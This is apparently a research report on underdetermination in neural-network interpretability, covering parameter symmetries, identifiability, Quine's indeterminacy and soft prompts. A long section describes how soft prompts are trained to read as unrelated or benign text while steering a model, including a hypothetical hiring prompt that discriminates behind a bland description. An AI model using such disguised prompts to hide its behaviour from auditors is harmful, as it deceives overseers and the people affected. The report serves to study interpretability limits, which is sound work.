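# Does the underdetermination of meaning in learned representations undermine neural network interpretability?

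## Learned parameters, behaviour and meaning

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and what it does depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. People design the chain, but a training procedure finds the parameters, and nobody picks them for their meaning. An interpretability method therefore ends with a researcher giving a human-readable account, or *reading*, of some of the learned parameters. A reading might be a sentence, an algorithm built from logic gates, or a label such as "detects French text".

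Each interpretability method has an *acceptance test*, a measurement that a reading must pass to count as correct. When two readings that cannot both be true pass the same test, the evidence *underdetermines* the choice between them. This raises the questions of how much underdetermination undermines interpretability, whether a reading can still be correct when its rivals also pass, which methods are badly affected, and what further evidence would identify the correct reading, if there is one.

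### How training sets the numbers

Take about the smallest network that has two layers. It multiplies its input x by one weight and the result by another:

y = w2·w1·x

The value in the middle, h = w1·x, is an *activation*, the number (in a real network, the vector, or list of numbers) that a layer produces for a particular input. Unlike parameters, activations change from input to input. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the general case the same way, with each layer's activations a function of the previous layer's, from the input to the output.

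Suppose the training data contain one example, with input 1 and target output 6. Training starts from arbitrary weights and scores them with a loss, here half the squared difference between output and target. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. From w1 = w2 = 1, the output is 1, which is 5 below the target, and the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −5. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.5 and the output rises to 2.25. The next two steps bring the output to about 4.25 and then 5.87. The loss includes the output and the target but has no term for h.

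Language models learn in the same way, with billions of parameters. They split text into word pieces called tokens and look up a learned vector, or *embedding*, for each one. The layers turn these embeddings into activations and finally into probabilities for the next token. In a *frozen* model, the parameters stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts something else, such as a few vectors placed in front of the input. The adjusted vectors can work well for a task yet read as text unrelated to it.

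### One behaviour, many settings

The weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 3 give y = 6x, as do 1 and 6, and −2 and −3. Any non-zero w1 works if w2 = 6/w1. Someone who knows only that the network multiplies by six therefore cannot conclude that "the first layer doubles its input", which is true only of the first of these three pairs.

The pair that training finds depends on where training starts. With very small steps, gradient descent on this network keeps w2² − w1² constant, so a run that begins at (0, 2.24) ends at (2, 3), one that begins at (0, 5.92) ends at (1, 6), and one that begins at (0, −2.24) ends at (−2, −3). The data and the final behaviour are the same in all three runs.

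*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general version, in which the two weights become matrices W1 and W2. Multiplying W1 by any invertible matrix Q and W2 by the inverse of Q changes the activations in between but leaves the output the same. In the two-weight network, Q is a single number, and setting it to a half turns (2, 3) into (1, 6). This freedom is so large that, for a task where a network learns the places of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues give a perfect solution whose hidden activations, plotted together, form the shape of an elephant.

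They found that robustness to noise in the *parameters* forces the hidden activations to reflect the task, while neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor low error on new data does. In the two-weight case, an error in x comes out six times larger whichever pair the network uses, but random errors in the weights produce an output error that grows with w1² + w2². This sum is 37 for (1, 6), 13 for (2, 3), and at its lowest, 12, when both weights equal √6, about 2.45. The signs are still undetermined, since two negative weights do equally well. With matrices, the remaining freedom is a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, which doesn't change the similarities between activations.

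Real networks put a non-linear function between the layers, so most choices of Q no longer cancel. For the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that two changes still do. One can reorder the neurons of a layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the changes that other components allow. The attention mechanism, by which a language model moves information between tokens, allows many. Two of its matrices, the query and key weights, affect the output only through their product, so any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the output.

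*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out to prove that, for the feedforward architecture it defines, the parameters of equivalent networks differ only by reordering and rescaling. Networks count as equivalent here only if they agree on every input in the domain. Agreement on a test set is a much weaker condition, and Braun and colleagues name finite training data as a further source of multiplicity.

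### Three gaps

The two-weight example concerns the step from behaviour to parameters. Going from parameters to an interpretation takes two more steps, and discussions of interpretability often conflate the three.

Different parameters can produce the same behaviour, but this is hardly a problem when a researcher has the network and can inspect every weight. It becomes a problem when someone generalises from one network to all networks that do the same task. It is also a problem when a method trains the object it is then used to interpret, such as a learned prompt, and only behaviour constrains the training.

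Knowing every weight in a network may still leave open which computation it performs. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any activation above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The neuron's weights fix the sum but not the threshold. How later layers use the activation may settle the threshold, unless they use both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining a mechanistic explanation as two parts: a circuit (the subset of the network's components said to perform the computation) and a mapping from activations to the values of an algorithm's variables. The activations can be read from the network, but the researcher has to find the mapping.

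The last gap is between the computation and what it means in words. Suppose everyone agrees that a network doubles its input and then triples the result. It might be converting hours into half-hours and then into ten-minute slots, or insects into sides of insects and then into legs, and the arithmetic would be identical. Philosophers separate the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that does the causal work, from its *content*, the thing it stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. There is no agreement on what makes a vehicle stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Candidates include its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. Checking the training data would quickly settle whether the network's inputs are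 hours or insects, but deciding between "insects" and "things with six legs" would take longer.

Evidence can support one claim about a network without supporting a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If an *intervention*, an experiment that overwrites the activations, changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, though researchers often report both that way.

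### Identifiability

Statisticians have long had terms for this. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two parameter settings *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same probability distribution for the data, and a model *identifiable* if no two distinct settings are equivalent. *Local* identifiability is weaker, and requires only that a setting have no equivalents in its immediate neighbourhood.

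*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives a test for local identifiability. Under weak regularity conditions, a parameter setting is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. That matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. If it is singular, the parameters can move in some direction without a detectable effect on the data. For the two-weight network at (2, 3), with input 1 and standard normal noise added to the output, the matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its determinant is 9·4 − 6·6 = 0, so it is singular. In the undetectable direction, w2 falls by 3 units for every 2 that w1 gains.

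This is less of a problem than it seems, because a *function* of the parameters can be identifiable when the parameters are not. Dufour and Hsiao build this into their definitions. The product w1·w2 equals 6 in every equivalent setting, so we can safely make claims about the product but not about w1 alone.

Assumptions can also make the weights identifiable. If the two weights must be equal, only (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45) remain, and each is identified locally but not globally. If the weights must also be positive, only (2.45, 2.45) remains. That answer is right only if the network's weights are in fact equal and positive, which cannot be determined from the data. Much of the argument over interpretability methods is about assumptions of this kind.

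Méloux and colleagues extend the idea of identifiability from parameters to explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. In this report's terms, only one reading passes the acceptance test.

### Underdetermination and the indeterminacy of translation

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know they did not buy six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought, say, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, saw two versions of the problem. In the first, a failed prediction shows that at least one of many assumptions is wrong, but not which.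 In the second, now known as contrastive underdetermination, a successful prediction supports every theory that makes it, including theories nobody has thought of. For example, an experiment that refuted the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, since light might be something else.

Many philosophers are not persuaded by underdetermination arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that theories which fit today's evidence equally well may become distinguishable as instruments improve, and Philip Kitcher asked the sceptic to produce an actual rival before anyone worries. Laudan and Leplin's reply is reassuring for interpretability, because researchers keep developing new kinds of intervention. But with neural networks the rivals are often easy to build (the three above took a few lines of arithmetic), so Kitcher's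 reply offers no such reassurance.

In the best-known example from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other rabbits (the speaker assents) and at an owl (the speaker dissents). A second linguist has written down "undetached rabbit part". Every scene with a rabbit also contains undetached rabbit parts, so each assent supports both translations equally. To decide between the two, the first linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case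 a yes would again fit both translations.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. Noam Chomsky objected that all science is underdetermined by evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables. Quine answered that fixing every physical fact would settle the facts about tables but still leave translation open. According to *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, the choice between two incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one of them true, and *indeterminate* if no fact does.

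The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes two versions of the thesis, which differ in strength. Quine believed he had a trivial proof of the version about the reference of single words, since one can systematically reassign what the words refer to and adjust the predicates to compensate. This closely resembles the case of Q and its inverse. He had no proof of the version about the import of whole sentences, and later called it a "conjecture". A translation has to preserve the links among sentences as well as the links between sentences and the world, and it is far from obvious that two conflicting translations could do both. Quine did not deny that people translate successfully every day.

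*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) likens engineers puzzling over what a black-box algorithm designates to Quine's linguist. The comparison fits the gap between computation and words, but it fits the other two gaps poorly, because the linguist has only assent and dissent to go on, while a researcher with the weights can read and overwrite any activation. Full access does not refute Quine, who claimed that translation remains indeterminate even given *all* the physical facts. Still, a safety auditor has little reason to worry about the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". The rival interpretations that matter for an audit are those that predict different behaviour on some untested input or under some untested intervention.

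### Harmless variety and real conflict

Not every pair of different accounts is a pair of rivals. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, quotes Quine's own example: swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook and the result formally contradicts the original, yet any sensible reader would call it the same theory in odd vocabulary. Renumbering the neurons in a layer is the same sort of change. (Johannesson goes on to prove that a large class of theories also have rivals that are *not* mere rewordings, so the harmless cases do not exhaust the problem.)

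Descriptions at different levels can also be compatible. A biologist may explain an animal by its organs or by its cells, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a network to have one true decomposition either. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they share the same goal and the same way of simplifying, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The condition about location is debatable, because a network might run the same algorithm in two places, and both explanations would then be true unless one of them ruled out any other location. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a different criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

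For most purposes, researchers can use a rougher check, which is to change the network in a way that leaves the evidence the same and see whether the interpretation is still true. Renumbering the neurons can make "neuron 17 detects curves" false, but "some neuron in this layer detects curves" stays true, and the neuron's number rarely matters. Changing the two weights without changing the output leaves "the network multiplies by six" true but can make "the first layer doubles its input" false, so observing the outputs alone doesn't justify the claim about the first layer.

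## Soft prompts that read as unrelated text

People usually tell a language model what to do in words. To sort film reviews, someone might type "Is this review positive or negative?" before each one, and the model turns the words into embeddings. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) learned the embeddings directly. The result is a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of vectors that goes before the input of a frozen model and need not match the embeddings of any tokens.

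A soft prompt's vectors have the same format as the embeddings of real tokens, so each one can be replaced with its nearest token to produce text. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*, using small models, that this text can be almost anything. They trained prompts that worked well for one task but whose nearest tokens read as the instructions for another task, or as a line of computer code.

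### Prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues put a table of learnable vectors in front of the embedded input to T5, a family of language models from Google. They ran the frozen model, scored its output against the correct label, and used gradient descent to adjust only the table. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks, prompts for that model did as well as retraining all its weights, but prompts for smaller models did worse than retraining.

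The loss has a term for the label but none for how the vectors read as text, much as the loss for the two-weight network had no term for the value in the middle. Many different prompts can therefore perform the task. Lester and colleagues trained five for each task on the same frozen model. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the five averaged 91.1% and the best scored 91.3%, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over another. A majority vote among them scored 91.7%, which shows that prompts with nearly equal scores can still make different mistakes.

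### Nearest-token projection

*Nearest-token projection* converts a soft prompt to text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding matches it best. Khashabi and colleagues measured the match by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. This is a natural choice because GPT-2, the model they used, scores candidates for the next token the same way.

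Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (0, 1) and "code" at (−1, −1). Two learned vectors then get these scores:

| Learned vector | "good" | "bad" | "code" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 | "good" |
| (3, −5) | 3 | −5 | 2 | "good" |

Both vectors are read as "good". But as prompts they would have opposite effects if the model used only the sign of the second number, labeling reviews correctly when it is positive and swapping the labels when it is negative.

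Vectors like these are common. Any vector (x, y) with positive x reads as "good" as long as y lies between −2x and x, so when x = 3, y can be anything from −6 to 3. The two vectors above still read as "good" if we measure closeness by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the tokens nearest to each vector in their learned prompts, and these tokens hinted at the subject matter but did not describe the task. The nearest tokens to a single learned vector were often similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which did not happen with random vectors. Prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, often had "science" and "technology" among their neighbours. However, the tokens made little sense when read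 in order, and in prompts of 100 vectors several positions often had the same neighbours.

### The waywardness hypothesis

Khashabi and colleagues asked how far the reading of a prompt could drift from its behaviour. Write ℓ(p) for the loss of a prompt p on test data, p* for the best prompt of a given length, and read(p) for the nearest-token projection. Their hypothesis is that for every model, dataset and prompt length L there is a small number Δ such that, for *any* text t of L tokens, some soft prompt p̃ meets two conditions:

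|ℓ(p̃) − ℓ(p*)| < Δ

read(p̃) = t

The first condition requires p̃ to do the task almost as well as the best prompt, and the second requires it to read as t. The same Δ has to hold for every text, including text that contradicts the task. The hypothesis doesn't define "small", so its strength depends on the gap that experiments find.

"Any text" is not literally true for the dot product, because some tokens can never score highest. If the toy vocabulary had a fourth token, "film", at (0.1, 0.1), it would lie inside the triangle formed by the other three, and the highest dot product always goes to a corner of the triangle. No vector would be read as "film". Even the embedding of "film" itself scores only 0.02 with "film", but 0.1 with "good". The experiments came close enough to their target texts that such tokens cannot have been common in those texts.

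To find wayward prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here E(t) is the sequence of embeddings for the target text, so the penalty is the average squared distance between the learned vectors and those embeddings. The weight γ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task, and it was 0.01 in the main experiments. The penalty uses distance because a reading changes abruptly from one token to another, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient.

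The toy example shows why such a penalty might barely affect task performance. Suppose the target is "good", at (1, 0). The vector (3, −5) is at a squared distance of 2² + 5² = 29, which adds 0.29 to the loss. But (1, −0.5) has the same effect on the model, because its second number is also negative, and it adds only 0.0025. The vector (1, 0.5) has the opposite effect and also adds only 0.0025. Training can therefore keep the vector close to the target text and still produce whichever behaviour the task requires.

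### What the experiments found

The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five datasets in which the model sorts short texts into classes. Khashabi and colleagues chose 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each dataset and target text, they trained one prompt with the penalty and one of the same length without it, both starting from the embeddings of the target text. They did this with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, for a total of 930 runs with the penalty.

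| Dataset | What the model sorts | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News by topic, 4 classes | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective, 2 classes | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
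| TREC | Questions by type of answer, 6 classes | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

The losses are relative, so a fall from 50.3% to 49.3% counts as 2%. Word overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of the reading's words that appear in the target with the share of the target's words that appear in the reading. On four of the datasets, the prompts read almost exactly as the unrelated text and lost at most 2% of their accuracy. TREC was the exception, with an overlap of 86% and a loss of 2.3%. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to learn for that dataset.

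An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. In one SST-5 example, the target was a sentence ending in "passive sheep" and the prompt read "terrible sheep". In another, the target was a line of code that keeps a number within limits, and the prompt had the word "terrible" in the middle of the code. One AGNews prompt included the word "Category", which was not in its target. These wrong words look like traces of the real task, since "terrible" is a natural label for a bad review, and an alert reader might have learned more from them than from the rest of the prompt. But "Messi" also appeared in an AGNews prompt, so a wrong word may not reveal the task, and higher overlap leaves fewer such clues.

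On all five datasets, the loss was slightly larger when the target text was an instruction than when it was a random sentence (3.3% against 0.7% on SST-5, for instance). Perhaps vectors close to a real instruction still push the model a little towards following it. If so, the text near a prompt has some influence on its behaviour, but training can overcome most of it.

Soft prompts need some length to both solve a task and read as unrelated text. On AGNews, prompts of four vectors that kept their accuracy had less than 60% overlap with the target text, while those of 14 or more had almost perfect overlap and lost little accuracy. Doing both was easier with larger models. On SST-2, with overlap above 98%, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), between 0.5% and 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion).

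To test whether a true reading is easier to achieve than an unrelated one, Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true descriptions of each task and trained prompts to read as those. Compared with prompts trained without the penalty, these lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, against about 1.4% for the prompts with unrelated readings. True descriptions did better on TREC (a loss of 0.5% rather than 2.3%) and worse on Subj (4.1% rather than 1.5%). In absolute terms, mean accuracy over the five datasets was 81.1% with true readings and 80.7% with unrelated ones.

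The control supports the claim that, among prompts trained for a task, those that read as a description of it work about as well as those that read as something else. Khashabi and colleagues take the result as further evidence for a broader claim, that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved". That is badly put, because the prompts make the model solve the task.

### Why readings and behaviour come apart

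The first part of their explanation is that a text has only one sequence of embeddings, but infinitely many vectors read as the same token. They prove this for any proper measure of distance by showing that every vector within half the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding must read as that token. In the toy vocabulary, the nearest embedding to "good", at (1, 0), is "bad", 1.41 away. Every vector within 0.7 of (1, 0) therefore reads "good", including (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

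This proof doesn't cover the projection used in the experiments, which picks the token with the largest dot product, because the dot product is not a distance. But a simpler argument does. Doubling a vector doubles all of its dot products, so the same token still has the largest one. Repeated doubling therefore gives infinitely many vectors that project to that token.

Different vectors can share an accurate reading. If a method grouped vectors by what they make the model do and labeled each group accurately, infinitely many vectors would share each label. A shared reading is a problem when the vectors have different effects. The second part of the explanation is that a soft prompt enters before the first layer, so all the layers above can act on small differences between vectors, and deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their inputs. The trend across the four sizes of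 GPT-2 fits this, although the larger models are wider as well as deeper.

Later experiments have shown that a frozen model can extract long passages from a single input vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a given passage. The model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required the model to generate the whole passage without error, and it still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average.

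Tarasov and colleagues also tested the role of depth more directly than the GPT-2 comparison could. They cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and measured how much text one vector could hold. For Qwen3-8B the answer was 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Larger models generally held more as well. (There was an exception to the trend with depth: SmolLM2-1.7B held 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.)

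Many different vectors can produce the same passage. Kuratov and colleagues started from different random vectors and found that two solutions for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Points on the straight line between two solutions introduced errors. Tarasov and colleagues found equally good solutions at nearly right angles to each other, even from the same starting point. Vectors that read as the same text can also produce many different behaviours.

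*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts improved the predictions of a model that had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases, but could not make them optimal for a mixture of two particular coins. This does not contradict the waywardness hypothesis, which compares a prompt with the best prompt for the task rather than the best possible predictor.

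### How far the result reaches

Khashabi and colleagues showed that a nearest-token reading, on its own, is poor evidence of what a prompt does. For each task, they had dozens of prompts with similar accuracy, but the prompts' readings could not all be true of the task. Still, anyone could run a prompt that read as an instruction to write a question, see that the model was sorting film reviews, and reject the reading. This problem is much milder than Quine's, because ordinary evidence about behaviour rules out most of the rival readings.

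It becomes serious when that evidence is incomplete. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt treats a minority group unfairly, but its nearest-token reading is a bland description of ranking by merit. Customers read the description, try the prompt on a few applications, none of them from the group in question, and conclude that it is safe. They would have been better off without the reading, which gave them confidence and no information. (Models that describe activations in English raise a related worry, since a misleading description can still contain enough information to reconstruct the activation.)

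Trade in soft prompts was hypothetical in 2021 and is now easier to imagine. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a library of soft prompts that people can attach to a frozen model when they need a particular skill. The paper warns that freezing the model does not guarantee that an attached prompt is safe.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how often readings mislead when nobody is trying to make them misleading. Khashabi and colleagues were looking for wayward prompts and used a penalty designed to produce them, so their 62 successes on GPT-2 show that such prompts exist but not how common they are among ordinary prompts.

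Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on that question from six models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained prompts of 256 vectors with no target text and no penalty, then looked up the nearest token to each vector. In every model, the nearest token was still the starting token for between 84% and 100% of the vectors. But in five of the six models the vectors had moved a long way, with a median cosine similarity to the starting token of 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

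A vector can move far from its starting embedding and still have the same nearest token. At a cosine of 0.3, the part of the vector at right angles to the starting embedding is about three times as long as the part along it. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, that larger part can point in a direction that isn't close to any token's embedding, so the starting token remains the nearest. In the sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS, the vectors barely changed direction (a cosine of 0.999), yet the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the frozen model's predictions and those of the more heavily trained model it was optimized to imitate. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and found that the prompt made the model more likely to write words such as "But" and "Check", and to question its intermediate results.

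The words nearest to these prompts mostly reflect where training began. This casts some doubt on one of the encouraging findings from Lester and colleagues, who sometimes initialized prompts with the names of the classes and found that those names were often still among the nearest tokens after training. They suggested that the prompt stores the expected answers for reference, but the names might simply have remained from initialization. That can't explain every case, however, because class names also appeared near prompts that had started from random numbers.

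The starting point matters in the waywardness experiments too. Khashabi and colleagues began each search at the target text, so some of the overlap may have come from the starting point rather than the penalty. The penalty did contribute, since the overlap rose as they increased its weight. But if prompts tend to keep the reading they start with, misleading prompts may be even easier to produce than the 2021 experiments suggested.

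Another limit is that Khashabi and colleagues tested only one way of reading soft prompts, nearest-token projection. They argue that almost any rule for turning vectors into tokens will give infinitely many vectors the same reading, but as with the imaginary method that groups vectors by their effects, this doesn't make the readings wrong. Nearest-token projection is easy to fault because it compares a vector with the embedding table and ignores the layers that use it. Other methods take those layers into account. For example, *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trains a translator model to turn soft prompts into sentences. The 2021 result doesn't show whether such methods give more faithful readings.

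## Other ways of putting a soft prompt into words

The waywardness experiments leave open whether soft prompts are unreadable by any method or whether nearest-token projection is a poor way to read them. Later work suggests that both the prompt and the method matter, because some methods can read ordinary soft prompts fairly well, and some ways of training produce prompts that are easier to read.

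### Far from ordinary text

*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of embedding space from natural language, so comparing the two directly may mislead. Every vector has a nearest token, however far away, and a distant token may tell you little about what the soft prompt does. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), for example, a soft prompt that made a model write concisely had "London" among its nearest tokens, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

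Distance is only part of the explanation. The penalty in the waywardness experiments pulled the prompts towards real embeddings, but their readings were still wrong. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes four soft prompts of ten vectors each, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them. All 40 vectors were fairly close to the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine of about 0.8, so the projection gave addition and multiplication the same reading.

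### InSPEcT

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model process the soft prompt before anyone reads it. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks with their class names, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
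3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen target layer, overwrite the activations of the x's with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it treats the copied activations as another item on the list, it will write a description of the task.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on three Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the datasets from the waywardness experiments but left out TREC because its prompts had low accuracy and poor readings. The best descriptions named every class and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with reference descriptions. One prompt for SST-2 produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Longer prompts generally produced better descriptions, as did more accurate ones.

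The model might have borrowed these words from the example tasks, so Ramati and colleagues also tried an empty second prompt and a line of dummy Latin. The output was messier but still contained class names ("World! Business! Technology!"), which must have come from the soft prompt. But these names may not be a description of the soft prompt. A prompt that makes a model answer "positive" or "negative" might make those words more likely wherever someone copies its activations. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* gives a clear example of this. When asked to describe an ordinary soft prompt that made it answer in Spanish, the model gave every description in Spanish.

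Better evidence comes from SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI are misleading clues to the answer. For instance, "outside" tends to appear when the second sentence follows from the first. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the second prompt to ask which features the task used. When a clue word appeared in the output, the model usually overpredicted the linked answer on examples with that word. When no clue word appeared, there was no bias on average. The p-value for this difference (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹) probably overstates the evidence, because the test counted each prompt many times, at different stages of training and for different words. The result concerns how a prompt works, which a list of class names does not reveal.

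InSPEcT's main weakness is its choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues counted 1,024 possible pairs of source and target layers in Llama-3.1-8B and found that most produced nonsense. They picked the best pair by comparing the output with the true description, which an auditor would not have. An auditor could instead choose a pair using prompts for known tasks and hope it works on new ones. When they tried this on a large collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT's recall of the correct class names was zero. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, it produced "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which came almost word for word from one of Ramati and colleagues' example tasks in the second prompt, not from the soft prompt.

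### Training prompts to be readable

Another approach is to change the prompts. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set two criteria. They call a prompt *faithful* if its nearest-token text captures what the vectors do, and propose measuring this by the distance between the vectors and the tokens, or by how much the model's outputs or task performance change when the text replaces the vectors. They call a prompt *scrutable* if a person can understand the text, and measure this by perplexity, which is low when another language model (GPT2-XL) predicts the text well. By these criteria, a wayward prompt that reads as a clear instruction for the wrong task is scrutable but not faithful.

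In their main experiments, Patel and colleagues searched for prompts made of real tokens, which are faithful by construction, and rewarded both accuracy and low perplexity. On SST-2, with the small model DistilGPT2, adding the perplexity reward lowered the accuracy of five-token prompts from 81% to 71%. They call this a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance.

The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the prompts with lower perplexity were no easier to understand. The 81% prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" and the 71% prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". One of the 15-token prompts kept repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State", which is easy to predict but meaningless. (Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the search rewarded only low perplexity, as one would expect.) Lowering perplexity reduced accuracy, but requiring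 a prompt to make sense might not, since the soft prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained to read as true descriptions lost little accuracy.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports a change in training that made soft prompts more readable with little or no loss of effectiveness. The experiment trained two soft prompts of four vectors each to have the same effect on Gemma 3 4B as the instruction "Be concise." One prompt went in front of the user's message, as usual. The other filled the gap in short sentences such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". The two prompts closed 97% and 99% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. When asked what the first prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." When asked about the second, it answered "Be concise" and gave other answers that were also correct.

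The two prompts had nearly the same effect and were read the same way, so the difference in readability came from the prompts themselves. A tool trained to reconstruct activations on ordinary text reconstructed the first prompt's activations very badly in the middle of the network, and the second's much better. This fits the finding from Bailey and colleagues. But the ordinary prompt for answering in Spanish was much closer to normal text, and the model still couldn't describe it properly.

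This is preliminary because only two instructions were tested. A third target was harder to assess because it had no original instruction to recover. It was a dark literary style produced by altering the model's activations directly. The model's descriptions of the resulting prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer." These can be checked only against what the prompt does.

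### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. To get enough tasks for training, they generated 5,500 small classification datasets, each with five closely related classes (one had music, films, books, art and software). For each dataset, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the same model to turn each soft prompt into a description of its task, which was the list of class names.

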